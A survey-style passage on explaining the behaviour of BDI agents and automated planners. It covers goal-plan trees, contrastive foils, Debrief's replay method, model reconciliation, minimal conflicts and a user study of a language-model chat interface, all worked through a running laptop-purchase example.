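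A user may also accept the goal but object to the step. She may want the laptop but think that getting three quotes for a cheap model wastes time. Repeating that GetQuotes is a subgoal of BuyLaptop will not persuade her. She needs to know why the procedure includes that step, which depends on who wrote or taught it and for what reason.

#### A task that serves two goals

Suppose the finance department needs the same three quotes for its yearly review of laptop prices, and the assistant collects them once for both purposes. PML can represent this with two inference steps in the node set for relevance, one through the purchase and one through the review, either of which is sufficient.

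The wording is harder to get right because the sentence that reveals the hierarchy has room for only one high-level task. If ICEE mentions only the laptop purchase and the user then cancels it, the assistant will keep writing to suppliers for the other goal, and its earlier answer will look like a lie. An explanation should therefore include both goals whenever the task would continue after one of them was cancelled.

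A simple BDI agent might never face this problem, because it places the procedures for each goal in a separate stack. Unless a programmer arranged for the stacks to share results, the agent would run GetQuotes twice and contact every supplier twice. Each run would have one purpose, but the user would see two identical entries in her task list and would have to work out which one to ask about.

#### A condition that can never be met

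Suppose the specification names a model that only A and B sell, so GetQuotes can never finish. The termination support is still correct, because the step needs three suppliers and has two. ICEE would give the same true answer on Friday as on Monday, although by Friday the user needs different information.

The definition of termination requires only an unmet condition, so it does not distinguish "not yet" from "never". To tell them apart, the assistant must predict whether the condition will be met, and it can predict correctly only if it believes that no third supplier exists. But most BDI agents drop a goal once they believe it is impossible, so an assistant that believed this would have dropped GetQuotes and would have no running task to explain. A task that stays stuck is therefore usually one that the assistant still believes it can finish, and an explanation based on its beliefs will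 not include the fact that it cannot.

The execution history can still help. If the user learns that the step has been open for four days, that the assistant has written to 11 suppliers and that nine of them do not stock the model, she can work out that the specification is too strict and relax it. An assistant could also volunteer these facts when a step runs far longer than usual. McGuinness and colleagues planned further work on explaining failures and conflicts, so they evidently did not think the three supports were enough for such cases.

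#### A task with no natural end

Some tasks are not supposed to finish. *Knowledge-Based Systems Research* (Feigenbaum, Rosenbloom and Engelmore, 1990), a report on work at Stanford, describes GUARDIAN, a program for managing intensive-care patients that monitored respirator data in real time. An office assistant might similarly watch for a drop in laptop prices. If nobody gave the task a termination condition, the assistant can't cite an unmet one to explain why it is still working. It should instead say that nobody has told it to stop and explain why the task is relevant.

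### Replaying a decision

ICEE reads the preconditions in a stored procedure to learn why a task could start. Debrief, a system from the early 1990s, learned this by experiment. *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) describes how Debrief explained the decisions of a simulated fighter pilot after a mission. In one example, the pilot is on patrol when an unknown aircraft appears on its radar. A surveillance plane confirms that the aircraft is hostile, and the pilot shoots it down. The user reads a summary of the mission, selects the statement that the pilot started using its weapons, and asks why.

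Debrief answers in three stages:

1. It reconstructs the situation at the time of the decision from stored records of what had changed.
2. It reruns the decision in a copy of that situation, disconnected from the flight simulator, and checks that the pilot chooses the same action.
3. It removes features of the situation one at a time and reruns the decision. If the pilot now does something else, the missing feature was significant.

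Explaining the decision to use weapons took seven reruns with altered situations. Two showed that the other aircraft was relevant, and five identified which of its properties were relevant, such as being known to be hostile. The reruns also showed that the pilot might have flown closer under slightly different circumstances.

In the laptop example, this method would go back to 09:10 on Monday and delete the specification. The assistant would presumably request one instead of contacting suppliers, so the specification was significant. Deleting the user's job title would change nothing, so it would not appear in the explanation. This method saves developers from having to write down what each decision depends on. They have to tell Debrief what the agent's working memory contains and which decisions it should be able to explain, but not how the agent uses that memory.

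Debrief also works without a complete trace. More than 6,000 rules fired in a typical run of the simulated pilot, while Debrief stored several hundred entries about the mission. It saved what it learned from each rerun as new rules, so a later question about a similar decision needed fewer experiments. Johnson had US Naval Reserve fighter pilots assess the explanations and reports that the explanations were extremely helpful for checking the simulated pilot's behaviour and building confidence in it. He gives no figures, and the assessments were meant to guide development. The fighter pilots also often questioned claims within the explanations, so he added a way to ask why the simulated pilot believed something.

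Johnson acknowledges that Debrief may miss that a decision depended on something being absent, unless the developer represents the absence explicitly, for instance with the value "unknown". Removing one feature at a time also fails when two features are each sufficient. In the example, Debrief identifies both the electronic identification of the aircraft and the confirmation from the surveillance plane as factors, presumably because the pilot needed both. If either had been enough, removing one would have left the decision unchanged, and Debrief would have concluded that neither was significant. Similarly, if an assistant needs quotes for both a purchase and a price review, deleting either one still leaves a reason to get them, so a test of single deletions would find no purpose for the task.

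McGuinness and colleagues see some similarity between Johnson's approach and their treatment of the conditions that allow a task to start, but point out that his did not deal with relevance or termination. It leaves out termination because Debrief works by replaying a decision. The assistant decided at 09:10 to get quotes and has been waiting for replies since, so at two o'clock on Monday there is no recent decision to replay.

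### Explaining from a control plan

Schulman and Hayes-Roth worked at Stanford in the late 1980s with BB1, a blackboard architecture whose developers wanted it to explain its actions as well as control its reasoning and learn new strategies. The bibliography of Feigenbaum and colleagues lists ExAct, their module for explaining actions, under 1987 and two papers on strategic explanation under 1988. According to McGuinness and colleagues, the BB1 module explained actions by using the architecture's control plan, an explicit representation of the strategy that guides what the system does next.

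Southwick gives an example of a strategic explanation from car repair. A diagnostic program has three engine subsystems to check, and it checks the fuel system first because the symptoms point there. ICEE's relevance support would show only that checking the fuel system helps to find the fault. This is equally true of the other two subsystems, so that support would not explain why the program checks the fuel system first.

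The method works only if the system has a control plan. McGuinness and colleagues observe that CALO and most other intelligent architectures had none. SPARK could report that GetQuotes was part of BuyLaptop and that its precondition held. But ICEE had no strategy to report if the assistant wrote to supplier A before supplier B and neither the procedure nor a learned preference specified the order.

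## Why the assistant chose this procedure over another

If an assistant can charge a laptop to either the company's budget or a research grant and chooses the grant, ICEE can report that the user asked for a laptop and that the grant procedure's precondition held. But the budget procedure would also have produced a laptop, and its precondition may have held too. A user who wants to know why the assistant used her grant needs to know what ruled out the budget or, if nothing did, why the assistant ranked the grant higher.

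### Goal-plan trees

To explain a choice, a program needs a record of the options, and a goal-plan tree provides one. *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents* (Winikoff, 2026) builds the tree from two kinds of node. An action node is something the agent can do directly. It has no children, but has a precondition and a postcondition, which becomes true once the agent has done the action. A goal node has one or more children. If it is an AND node, the agent must do all of them, either in a set order or in any order. If it is an OR node, the agent does only one, and each option can have a condition for its use.

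A BDI agent's stored procedures fit this form well. Procedures that respond to the same event become options under an OR node, and the body of each becomes an AND node. Winikoff's example is an agent that wants coffee:

- Get coffee (OR)
  - Get kitchen coffee, if a staff card is available (AND, in order)
    - Get a staff card (OR)
      - Fetch its own card, if it has one
      - Fetch a colleague's card, if a colleague is available
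    - Go to the kitchen
    - Get coffee from the kitchen machine
  - Get office coffee, if Ann is in her office (AND, in order)
    - Go to Ann's office
    - Get a pod
    - Get coffee from Ann's machine
  - Get shop coffee, if it has money (AND, in order)
    - Go to the shop
    - Pay
    - Get coffee

The kitchen coffee is free but poor, Ann's is free and decent, and the shop's is good but expensive.

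OR nodes come in three types. At a free choice, the agent may take any option whose condition holds. At an ordered choice, it goes down a list and takes the first option whose condition holds. At an exclusive choice, no two conditions can hold at once, so only one option is available.

### Desires, beliefs and valuings

An agent can give three kinds of reason for an action. A desire is a goal it was pursuing, a belief is a condition it took to be true or false, and a valuing is a preference for one option over another. In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues take these from Bertram Malle's research on how people explain behaviour. A man explaining why he walked to the shop might say that he wanted a coffee (a desire), that Ann was out (a belief) and that he can't stand the kitchen machine (a valuing).

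Malle describes other kinds of explanation. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Agent Behavior* (Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer, 2011) lists four in all, including causal histories, which explain where someone's beliefs and goals came from, and enabling factors, such as a person's abilities. But according to Malle, most explanations of intentional behaviour give reasons.

Winikoff and colleagues argue that people will find software easier to understand if it explains itself in these familiar terms. They cite studies in which people used the same concepts to explain what robots did. BDI agents already store goals and beliefs, but they don't normally store valuings, so the researchers had to add those.

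Two surveys suggest that the addition was worthwhile. In the first, 109 people ranked five explanations of where an agent got its coffee. They preferred the two that compared the options concretely or combined a valuing with beliefs. A vague valuing, that this was the best coffee available, came last in two of the three groups, so a valuing seems to help mainly when it includes what the agent compared. In the second survey, about a software personal assistant, the presence of valuings best predicted which explanations people preferred. Winikoff and Sidorenko, in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, also found evidence that explanations with a single reason are too short. These surveys measured which explanations people liked, and those may differ from the ones they understood.

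### Fixed patterns

Earlier explanations of BDI agents used fixed patterns to choose which goals and beliefs to include. In *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, Broekens, Harbers and colleagues tested three patterns on an agent that makes pancakes. One gave the nearest goal above the action in the agent's goal tree, another the belief that enabled the action, and the third the next goal or action. Thirty people, ten for each pattern, rated explanations of 11 actions. The nearest goal was rated slightly higher on average, but the best pattern varied from action to action. When people built their own explanations from the tree, every action seemed to need at least one element besides the goal above it. *Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents* asked 20 trainees which of four explanation algorithms was most useful.

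For an agent that fetches its own staff card, the three patterns would give the explanations "to get a staff card", "because I have one" and "so that I can go to the kitchen". None of these explains why the agent chose to get coffee from the kitchen rather than from a nearby shop.

Winikoff credits Harbers and her colleagues with the earlier mechanism, but objects that it used particular patterns rather than a general algorithm and that they didn't link it to evidence on how people explain themselves. The second objection is a little harsh, since Harbers and her colleagues discussed Malle's scheme in 2011.

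### Answering "why did you do X?"

Winikoff's method extends the one in *Why Bad Coffee?*. It takes a goal-plan tree and an execution trace and collects reasons for an action X. If X is not in the trace, the answer is just that the agent didn't do X.

The desires come from X's ancestors, the goals above it in the tree. The method leaves out OR nodes because the option below is more informative. For example, wanting kitchen coffee already implies wanting coffee.

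The beliefs come from three places:

1. The preconditions of X and of every action before it in the trace, because without them the agent would not have reached X. The method removes any precondition that an earlier action was bound to bring about. The agent must be at the shop to get coffee there, for example, but it has just walked to the shop.
2. The conditions on X and on its ancestors, which made this path through the tree available.
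3. The failed conditions of alternatives. At a free choice, the method includes every option that was unavailable. At an ordered choice, it includes only those earlier in the list than the chosen option, because the agent never reached the later ones. At an exclusive choice it includes none, because the chosen option's condition already implies that the others failed.

Valuings come only from free choices. If the agent could have taken another option but did not, the method adds that the agent preferred the option it took.

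The version in *Why Bad Coffee?* included two kinds of reason that the 2026 definition omits. The agent could explain that it did something so that it could do something else later, or that it had already tried an alternative and failed, for instance because it walked to Ann's office and found that she had left for a meeting. Omitting the first kind probably does little harm, since people in the second survey did not favour explanations with such links. Omitting the second does more harm, because a failed attempt can be what the user didn't know about.

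Suppose the agent fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee there. A colleague's card was available and the agent had money, but Ann was not in her office. Asked why it fetched its own card, the agent has six reasons:

1. It wanted kitchen coffee (desire).
2. It had its own card (belief).
3. A staff card was available (belief).
4. Ann was not in her office (belief).
5. It preferred its own card to a colleague's (valuing).
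6. It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee (valuing).

### The foil as a filter

Six reasons are a lot for a question about a staff card, and the user probably had something narrower in mind. A contrastive question has the form "why did you do X instead of F?", where X is what happened (the fact) and F is what did not (the foil). People often leave the foil unsaid. A contrastive question is about something the agent did, unlike a hypothetical question, such as what the agent would have done without a card.

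Winikoff uses the foil to filter the full answer in three ways:

- He removes goals and conditions that lie above both X and F in the tree, because they would have supported either action.
- He removes the preconditions of earlier actions. Following Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, he assumes that a user who asks about X found nothing strange in what came before it.
- He removes failed alternatives and valuings from choices above the closest common ancestor of X and F. He keeps those at the common ancestor itself, because that is where the agent chose between the path to X and the path to F.

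If the user asks why the agent fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, the closest common ancestor of the two options is "get a staff card". Everything above that node applies to both cards, so the only reasons left are that the agent had its own card and preferred to use it.

The saving depends on the foil. The table compares this question with one about going to the shop, which Winikoff does not work through but which follows from his definitions:

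| Reason for fetching its own card | Instead of a colleague's card | Instead of going to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| It wanted kitchen coffee | Removed | Kept |
| It had its own card | Kept | Kept |
| A staff card was available | Removed | Kept |
| Ann was not in her office | Removed | Kept |
| It preferred its own card to a colleague's | Kept | Kept |
| It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Removed | Kept |

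The paths to the card and the shop separate at the top of the tree, so the filter removes nothing. It keeps Ann's absence and the agent's preference between cards, though neither helps explain why the agent chose the kitchen over the shop. The filter works by position in the tree, which is only a rough guide to relevance.

#### Unstated and valid foils

When the user doesn't name a foil, Winikoff's method applies the filter for every valid foil and keeps each reason that passes for at least one. The answer is the union of the sets E(X/f) over all valid foils f, where E(X/f) is the answer to "why X instead of f?"

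A valid foil F for an action X is an action that did not happen but could have happened in place of X. An exact check would require exploring other possible traces, so Winikoff uses a simpler test. The closest common ancestor of X and F must be an OR node, and each action must be a possible first step of its own branch. If the assistant fetched its own card, the valid foils are fetching a colleague's card, going to Ann's office and going to the shop. Including the shop as a foil is enough to keep all six reasons, so the question "why did you fetch your own card?", which names no foil, gets the full list.

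The test rejects some natural foils. A user might well ask why the agent is going to the kitchen instead of the shop. The shop is not a valid foil here because going to the kitchen is the second step of the agent's branch, after getting a card, and the agent had already made its choice by then. The definitions still give an answer if the user names the shop herself. If she only asks why the agent went to the kitchen, there are no valid foils and the union is empty, so a working system would have to fall back on the full answer.

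### How much shorter the answers get

Winikoff used 1,000 random trees to measure how many fewer reasons a contrastive answer contains than a full one. Each tree had at least 20 nodes, at most five levels and two to five children per goal. He based these dimensions on the pancake tree from the study by Broekens and colleagues. For every action in a tree, his program generated a trace containing that action. It then counted the reasons in the full answer and in the contrastive answer for each valid foil.

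The foil shortened the answer more when the full answer was longer. Once the full answer had more than ten reasons, the median contrastive answer stayed about the same length, however long the full answer was. Winikoff gives no overall percentage for the reduction, but in the coffee example the answer went from six reasons to two, a cut of two thirds. Contrastive answers were also much shorter for two trees from a competition for agent programs, one for an elevator controller and one for a logistics application.

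The filter only removes reasons, so the contrastive answers could not have been longer. The finding that their length levels off is more useful, because it suggests that the method can work for an assistant with a large library. But the test gave every valid foil the same weight, and users may ask about some far more often than others. It also covered only questions with a named foil, and it counted reasons without measuring whether anyone understood them. In Winikoff's separate experiment, people did not consistently prefer the shorter answers.

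### Preferences with no recorded ground

A choice is easiest to explain when the foil was unavailable. Ex-Plan, the system by Davies and Esfandiari, can also find when it became unavailable. It finds the stored procedure that produced the fact and one that could have produced the foil, choosing the most similar if there are several. It then lists the conditions that only the foil's procedure requires and searches the trace backwards for the last event that made each one false. In their example, a household robot orders beer instead of getting one from the fridge. Winikoff's method would give the explanation that there was no beer in the fridge. Ex-Plan also returns the event that made the robot stop believing there was beer in the fridge.

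Davies and Esfandiari acknowledge that if both procedures were available, Ex-Plan needs a record of why the agent selected one of them. Winikoff's method produces an answer, but it infers the preference from the choice. For example, the agent could have used a colleague's card and didn't, so it must have preferred its own. The answer would include a preference even if the agent had tossed a coin.

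An assistant often chooses one procedure over another because it comes earlier in a file. *No Pizza for You* (Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues) points out that programmers may rank an agent's options by their order in the file, or by criteria they never make explicit. Jason, a programming language for BDI agents, takes the first procedure in the file whose condition holds. *AgentSpeaX* (Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues) adapts the explanation method to Jason and includes a valuing in an explanation only if the agent has separate information about preferences.

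This avoids inventing preferences but can leave the answer incomplete. Suppose the agent's own card comes first in the file. Under Winikoff's rules for ordered choices, the answer to "why your own card instead of a colleague's?" is only that the agent had its own card. But a colleague's card was also available, and the agent chose its own because it was listed first. An assistant could give the true, if unimpressive, reason that its developer listed this option first.

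An assistant gives better answers when it records the reasons for its preferences. In *Why Bad Coffee?*, each option has a quality, a cost and a distance, so an agent that chose the kitchen can explain that the coffee there is worse than the shop's but cheaper and closer.

Cranefield and colleagues record effects on the user's values, such as health or wealth. Their example is a care robot that chooses an elderly person's meal. A pizza from a cheap multinational company raises the value "desire" by 20 points, for example, but other options are healthier or more sustainable. The importance of a value v for a goal g is

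CI(v) = sal(v, g) × f(T(v) − S(v))

Here sal(v, g) is how much the value matters for that goal, T(v) is its target level and S(v) is its current level. The developer chooses the function f. If the user's health is already close to its target, health counts for less and pizza becomes more likely. The robot could then explain that she had been eating well lately, which is more informative than a ranking alone. But current levels decay over time, so the trace would have to record them when the robot chooses. A user who disagrees with the choice may also want to know who decided that the pizza was worth 20 points.

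### Foils outside the tree

Suppose the user asks why the agent didn't make tea. The tree has no node for tea, so there is no common ancestor and nothing for the filter to compare. Ex-Plan has the same problem, because it looks for the foil in a fixed library of procedures. The agent should answer that it has no procedure for making tea. A developer could easily add this reply, and it would be especially useful in an assistant that learns, because the user could then teach it the procedure.

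Assistants that compute their steps by search don't have a fixed set of procedures in which to find the foil, the alternative the user asks about. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) answers questions about their plans by generating a hypothetical plan that includes the foil.

The tree may also contain a foil that the user did not have in mind. In one of Winikoff's scenarios, a robot flips a pancake with a spatula. The contrastive answer is that it has a spatula, which makes sense if the user expected it to toss the pancake in the air. A user who wondered why it flipped the pancake at that moment needs to know that the first side was ready, but the filter removes that reason. Winikoff therefore recommends making sure that the foil matches the user's expectation, for example by letting the user name it.

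### Preferences the assistant has learned

Imagine that the laptop assistant used to charge purchases to the company's budget. The user changed three of them to her research grant, and the assistant now prefers the grant. When she asks why it charged her laptop to the grant, the answer from Winikoff's method is that the assistant preferred the grant to the budget. This is true, but it leaves out that the preference came from her own changes.

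In Malle's terms, she needs the causal history of the preference, which a method limited to desires, beliefs and valuings cannot give. Winikoff and colleagues leave the preference relation in AgentSpeaX abstract. They suggest it could come from the order of the procedures, the designer's priorities, criteria for evaluating plans or some other mechanism. Learning would have to count as some other mechanism, and the answer would be the same whichever source the preference came from.

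As with learned procedures, the assistant needs a record of the preferences it had when it chose. AgentSpeaX attaches a time to every reason and works from a time-stamped trace, mainly because an agent may repeat an action many times. The trace records the agent's beliefs and available procedures at each point. AgentSpeaX's rule for valuings also assumes that the trace records which preferences the agent applied.

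Even an accurate record of the ranking may not give the assistant a reason it can put into words. The assistant doesn't know why the user moved those purchases to her grant. If it has learned only that she did so three times, those corrections are the best reason it can give.

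## Why a planner produced this plan

An automated planner works out the steps itself from a model of the task, whereas an assistant with stored procedures picks from courses of action that someone has already written or taught it. The model describes the current state, the goal and the available actions, each with preconditions, effects and usually a cost. The planner can use this model to calculate the result of any sequence of actions. It searches for a sequence that reaches the goal, preferably the one with the lowest total cost.

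Suppose the assistant plans the laptop purchase this way, and each day of waiting for approval adds 50 to a plan's total. Supplier A charges 1,000 and needs one day of approval, so its total is 1,050. Supplier B charges 900 but is not on the company's list of suppliers. Unlisted suppliers need five days on top of the usual one, so B's total is 1,200. The planner therefore orders from A. The user knows the prices and that B is unlisted, but doesn't know the rule about extra days. She expects B's total to be 950, so she asks why the assistant chose A.

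No procedure in a library records why the planner produced this plan. The planner could log the sequences it tried, in order, but that log would mainly interest someone debugging the planner. The reason has to come from the model's actions and costs, under which no other plan reaches the goal for less than 1,050. The user cannot check this by reading the plan she received, because it is a claim about every possible plan.

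### Planning again with the user's alternative

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues answer such questions in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* by making the planner do what the user expected. The user asks a contrastive question, and the system handles it in four steps:

1. It turns the foil into a constraint φ, for example that the plan must include ordering from B.
2. It adds φ to the planning model Π. Every plan for the resulting hypothetical model, Π × φ, is also a plan for Π that satisfies φ.
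3. The original planner solves the hypothetical model.
4. A separate program checks the new plan against the original model, and the user sees the two plans side by side with the differences highlighted.

The constraint is written in the same modelling language as the rest of the problem. To force the plan to include an order from B, the system creates a new fact, "has ordered from B", makes it an effect of ordering from B, and adds it to the goal. The planner doesn't have to be changed, because it receives this as another planning problem.

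For the laptop, the forced plan costs 900 + 6 × 50 = 1,200, which is 150 more than the plan with A, because B saves 100 on the price but adds 250 in approval days. The user now knows what her suggestion would cost, but not why B needs five extra days. Forcing further plans won't tell her, because the planner uses the same listing rule for all of them.

Krarup and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to question a plan for two warehouse robots. Half saw the two plans side by side with the differences and costs highlighted, and half saw only the plans. The median satisfaction rating was 4 out of 5 in the first group and 3 in the second. But some participants in the first group still wanted to know the rules behind the plan or the logic behind a particular action.

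An earlier study by the same researchers suggested that contrastive questions cover most of what people ask about plans. Fifteen participants asked 168 questions about three plans, and 151 of the questions fell into seven contrastive types. The most common type, with 75 questions, was why the plan included a certain action at all. Unlike the laptop user, those participants already knew the planning model well, so they had little reason to ask about its rules.

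#### Plans that comply without helping

A planner can satisfy a constraint and still miss the user's point. In the warehouse example, a user asks why the robot Tom doesn't prepare a particular shelf. The planner sends Tom to prepare it and then continues much as before. The plan now takes 23 time units instead of 20, and nobody uses the shelf.

In the planner's solution, which takes 29 time units, Tom carries a pallet to the shelf, puts it down, picks it up again and delivers it somewhere else. Similarly, if the laptop user asks why the assistant didn't ring supplier B, a planner could add a call to B and then order from A. She might conclude that calling B is a waste of time, although she meant to ask about buying from B. Krarup and colleagues therefore worked out a stricter constraint that requires the suggested action to contribute to a goal through an unbroken chain of causes.

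#### Time limits and better plans

Replanning has to be quick enough for a conversation. Krarup and colleagues generated 840 random questions about 12 benchmark problems and limited planning to three minutes for most of them. The median extra planning time was under four seconds for every problem. The planner found no plan in time for 86 questions. It failed most often on questions that banned an action from the plan, with 30 failures out of 120.

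Some of the random constraints led to better plans than the original. In one problem about moving crates, the best constraint cut the plan's duration from about 256 to 171 by steering the search away from an unpromising region. When a user's suggestion leads to a better plan, the assistant has no good reason to give for its first plan and should say that the suggestion is better.

### Correcting the user's picture of the task

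The laptop user is missing a rule, and model reconciliation looks for that rule directly. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) object that most earlier planners explained their decisions in terms of their own models, a "soliloquy" that helps only people who share the model. They propose finding the smallest correction to the user's model that makes the plan the best one under that model.

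A model reconciliation problem consists of two models of the same task, the planner's (M_R) and the user's (M_H), and a plan π* that is optimal in the planner's model. Optimal means that C(π*, M_R) = C*(M_R), where C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M, or infinity if the plan doesn't work there, and C*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan in M.

Each model is rewritten as a set of small statements, Γ(M), such as "placing an order requires a signed form". An edit adds or removes one statement in the user's model, and always brings it closer to the planner's. An explanation is a set of edits that turns M_H into a new model M′ in which the plan is nearer to optimal:

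C(π*, M′) − C*(M′) < C(π*, M_H) − C*(M_H)

The explanation is complete if C(π*, M′) = C*(M′), meaning that no plan in the corrected model is better than the one the user received. A minimally complete explanation is a complete explanation with the fewest edits. A later book, *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), defines explanations as complete, so it excludes updates that only narrow the gap between the two values.

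In the laptop example, the costs look like this:

| Model | Order from A | Order from B | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's model | 1,050 | 1,200 | A |
| User's model before the correction | 1,050 | 950 | B |
| User's model after the correction | 1,050 | 1,200 | A |

In the user's model, the plan is 100 more expensive than the best plan. Adding the listing rule to that model closes the gap with a single edit, so no explanation could be smaller. The assistant only needs to say that unlisted suppliers take five extra days to approve. It can leave out the prices, the form and the approver because the user is right about those.

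Chakraborti and colleagues find the smallest correction by searching through possible models, starting from the user's and applying edits until the plan becomes optimal. The search is slow because each candidate model is itself a planning problem. On four block-stacking problems, it took between 2 and 19 seconds when the two models had three differences, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours when they had ten.

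How much reading this saves the user depends on the task. In other tests with ten differences, two or three corrections were enough for block-stacking problems, and one or two were enough for planetary rover problems. In a logistics task with five differences, the exact method needed four or five corrections, so it saved the user little or no reading.

The method also assumes that the user can plan as well as the planner. Once she knows the listing rule, she has to work out for herself that A is cheaper. This is easy with two suppliers, but with a plan of 40 steps she could accept every correction and still not see why the plan is best. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* acknowledges that people aren't perfectly rational but cites studies in which the explanations were useful anyway. Forcing the foil helps here because the planner does the arithmetic. An assistant could reasonably give both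 answers, the extra 150 and the rule that causes most of it.

#### True corrections that mislead

The smallest correction can be true and still leave the user with false beliefs. Suppose supplier A also charges 200 for delivery and takes 200 off for company customers. Its total is still 1,050, and the user knows about neither the charge nor the discount. The assistant then has two minimally complete explanations. It can tell her about the listing rule, as before, or only about the discount. If it tells her only about the discount, she thinks that A costs 850 and B costs 950, so she accepts the plan while being wrong about the cost of both suppliers.

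Her agreement won't last, either. When she finds out about the delivery charge, she will again think A costs 1,050, while B still costs 950. The listing rule alone has the same problem. If she knows the rule and then learns about the delivery charge but not the discount, she will think A costs 1,250 and B costs 1,200.

Chakraborti and colleagues describe the same weakness in a robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its body before it moves. A user who learns only that the arm must be tucked will accept the robot's plan. If she later learns that the body must be lowered too, the plan will seem to be missing a step, because nobody told her that tucking the arm also lowers the body.

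Their remedy is a monotonic explanation, one that no further true correction can undo. For the laptop, the shortest one contains the listing rule and the discount. Learning about the delivery charge then raises her estimate of A from 850 to 1,050, which is still below 1,200. Monotonic explanations take longer to compute. For the block-stacking problems with ten differences, the search took 5 to 18 minutes, compared with at most about two minutes for the smallest correction. The explanations also grew from two or three statements to three to five.

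Even a monotonic explanation may have equally short alternatives, and length doesn't show which one a user would prefer. According to a survey, *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), users place different value on corrections that are equivalent in theory. An assistant that always picks the shortest explanation and breaks ties at random may therefore tell the laptop user about the discount when the listing rule would help her much more with her next purchase.

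Chakraborti and colleagues defend leaving things out by pointing out that doctors also tell patients less than they tell other doctors. Their main ethical concern is dropping the requirement that corrections agree with the planner's model, because the planner could then deceive people with explanations it has marked as false. The discount shows that a planner can meet this requirement and still mislead a user. A developer who cares what the user believes afterwards would have to check the user's corrected model for large remaining errors, as well as checking that the user would accept the plan.

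### Showing which wishes conflict

Users often have no specific alternative plan in mind but want to know why the plan doesn't satisfy all their wishes. Eifler and Hoffmann (2020), in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, built a tool that lets such users look at a plan, change which wishes must be met, and ask for another plan. They assume that users can't say in advance how much each wish is worth to them.

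The explanation is a minimal conflict, which is a set of wishes that no plan can satisfy together, though some plan can satisfy the rest if any one wish is dropped. If the laptop user wants to buy from B and to keep the total under 1,100, those two wishes form a minimal conflict because no plan satisfies both, but each can be satisfied without the other.

Larger conflicts are hard to spot by eye. In Eifler and Hoffmann's example, two trucks deliver five packages on limited fuel, and the user has 11 wishes about destinations, routes and the order of deliveries. These wishes contain ten minimal conflicts, including one among four wishes, any three of which are compatible. If the user asks why the red truck doesn't avoid a certain road, the tool can answer that avoiding it would prevent packages 0 and 2 from travelling in the same truck.

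Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, add minimal corrections, which are smallest sets of wishes to drop so that a plan can satisfy the rest. In their example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Dinner and the match clash, so the parent can drop either one, but dropping the shopping wouldn't help. Every correction must include at least one wish from each conflict, so a program can compute the corrections from the conflicts.

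A similar problem arises within a single foil when the user asks for actions that can't all fit into one plan. *RADAR-X* (2020) describes two ways for an interface to respond. The interface can show her the actions that clash and ask her to remove one, or it can offer the largest parts of her suggestion that would work and let her choose among them.

An advantage of conflicts is that the assistant needs to know what the user wants but not what she believes. But they leave out the facts that cause the clash. If the assistant says that she can't have B for under 1,100, she will probably give up B or raise her limit. If it also tells her about the listing rule, she might ask the purchasing department to put B on the list.

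### Asking about conflicts in conversation

The number of conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of wishes, so some have to be selected and put into words. Fouilhé and colleagues used a language model for this and tested it with 131 people recruited online. They randomly assigned 65 participants to an interface with fixed questions and template answers, and 66 to a chat where they could type freely or click a suggested question.

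The participants had to plan a day for a parent and two children, with 19 possible activities, 224 minimal conflicts and one car that only the parent could drive. Each activity was worth one to three points. Participants chose which activities to insist on, learned whether a plan existed, asked questions and tried again, for up to 15 minutes. They earned a bonus of up to £5 for getting close to the maximum of 27 points. To reach the maximum, they had to give up six activities, including the parent's drink with friends, one of the few worth three points.

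In the chat version, the language model translated each question into one of six formal types, such as "why is this not satisfied?" or "how can I achieve this?" A conventional program then supplied the conflicts and corrections. The model phrased the reply but did none of the planning. Neither the model nor the program had information about what the activities were worth, so they couldn't give participants the answer.

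| Measure | Template interface | Language-model interface |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 65 | 66 |
| Average best score (maximum 27) | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Reached the maximum | 9 | 10 |
| Average time | 14.0 minutes | 13.9 minutes |
| Average number of questions | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The scores were practically the same. Fouilhé and colleagues observe that the chat group tended to reach higher scores after fewer attempts, but the difference was not statistically significant and disappeared when they measured progress by time. The chat group did rate its interface significantly higher for helping to improve plans and making the task easier.

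Chat users asked half as many questions, but each one covered more. A question such as "can I add anything else?" made the program check every remaining activity, so their 11.4 questions corresponded to about 42 queries. Much of this was due to the suggested questions, which made up 62% of those asked. The researchers had added the suggestions because people in a pilot study struggled to think of questions.

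In the chat group, participants who asked more questions also scored higher (a correlation of 0.33), but the template group showed no such link. Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that the chat benefits people who engage with it. An equally plausible explanation is that careful participants both ask more questions and plan better. Clicking through a fixed menu takes little thought, so the number of clicks could be a poor sign of care in the template group.

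Both groups received explanations, so the study can't show how much the explanations contributed. An earlier experiment, though, had found conflict explanations more effective than none. The researchers also excluded anyone who never used the explanations. The language model was GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025. It classified 91 of 100 sampled questions correctly, and current models would probably do better. The study did not measure whether the model's summaries matched the conflicts it received.

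### When the planner finds no plan

Office work mostly proceeds in separate steps, but a car's speed or a generator's fuel level changes continuously between decisions. Engineers call systems with both kinds of change hybrid systems. Sarwar's doctoral thesis, *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2025), extends forced replanning and model reconciliation to them.

The replanning part handles eight kinds of contrastive question, including whether the plan could have been shorter. Sarwar's tool also replans repeatedly with tighter limits to find the best alternative that the planner can produce, because comparing the original plan with a poor alternative would mislead the user. If the laptop planner, when forced to use B, had stopped at a plan costing 1,400, the user would think that her suggestion wasted 350, when the true figure is 150.

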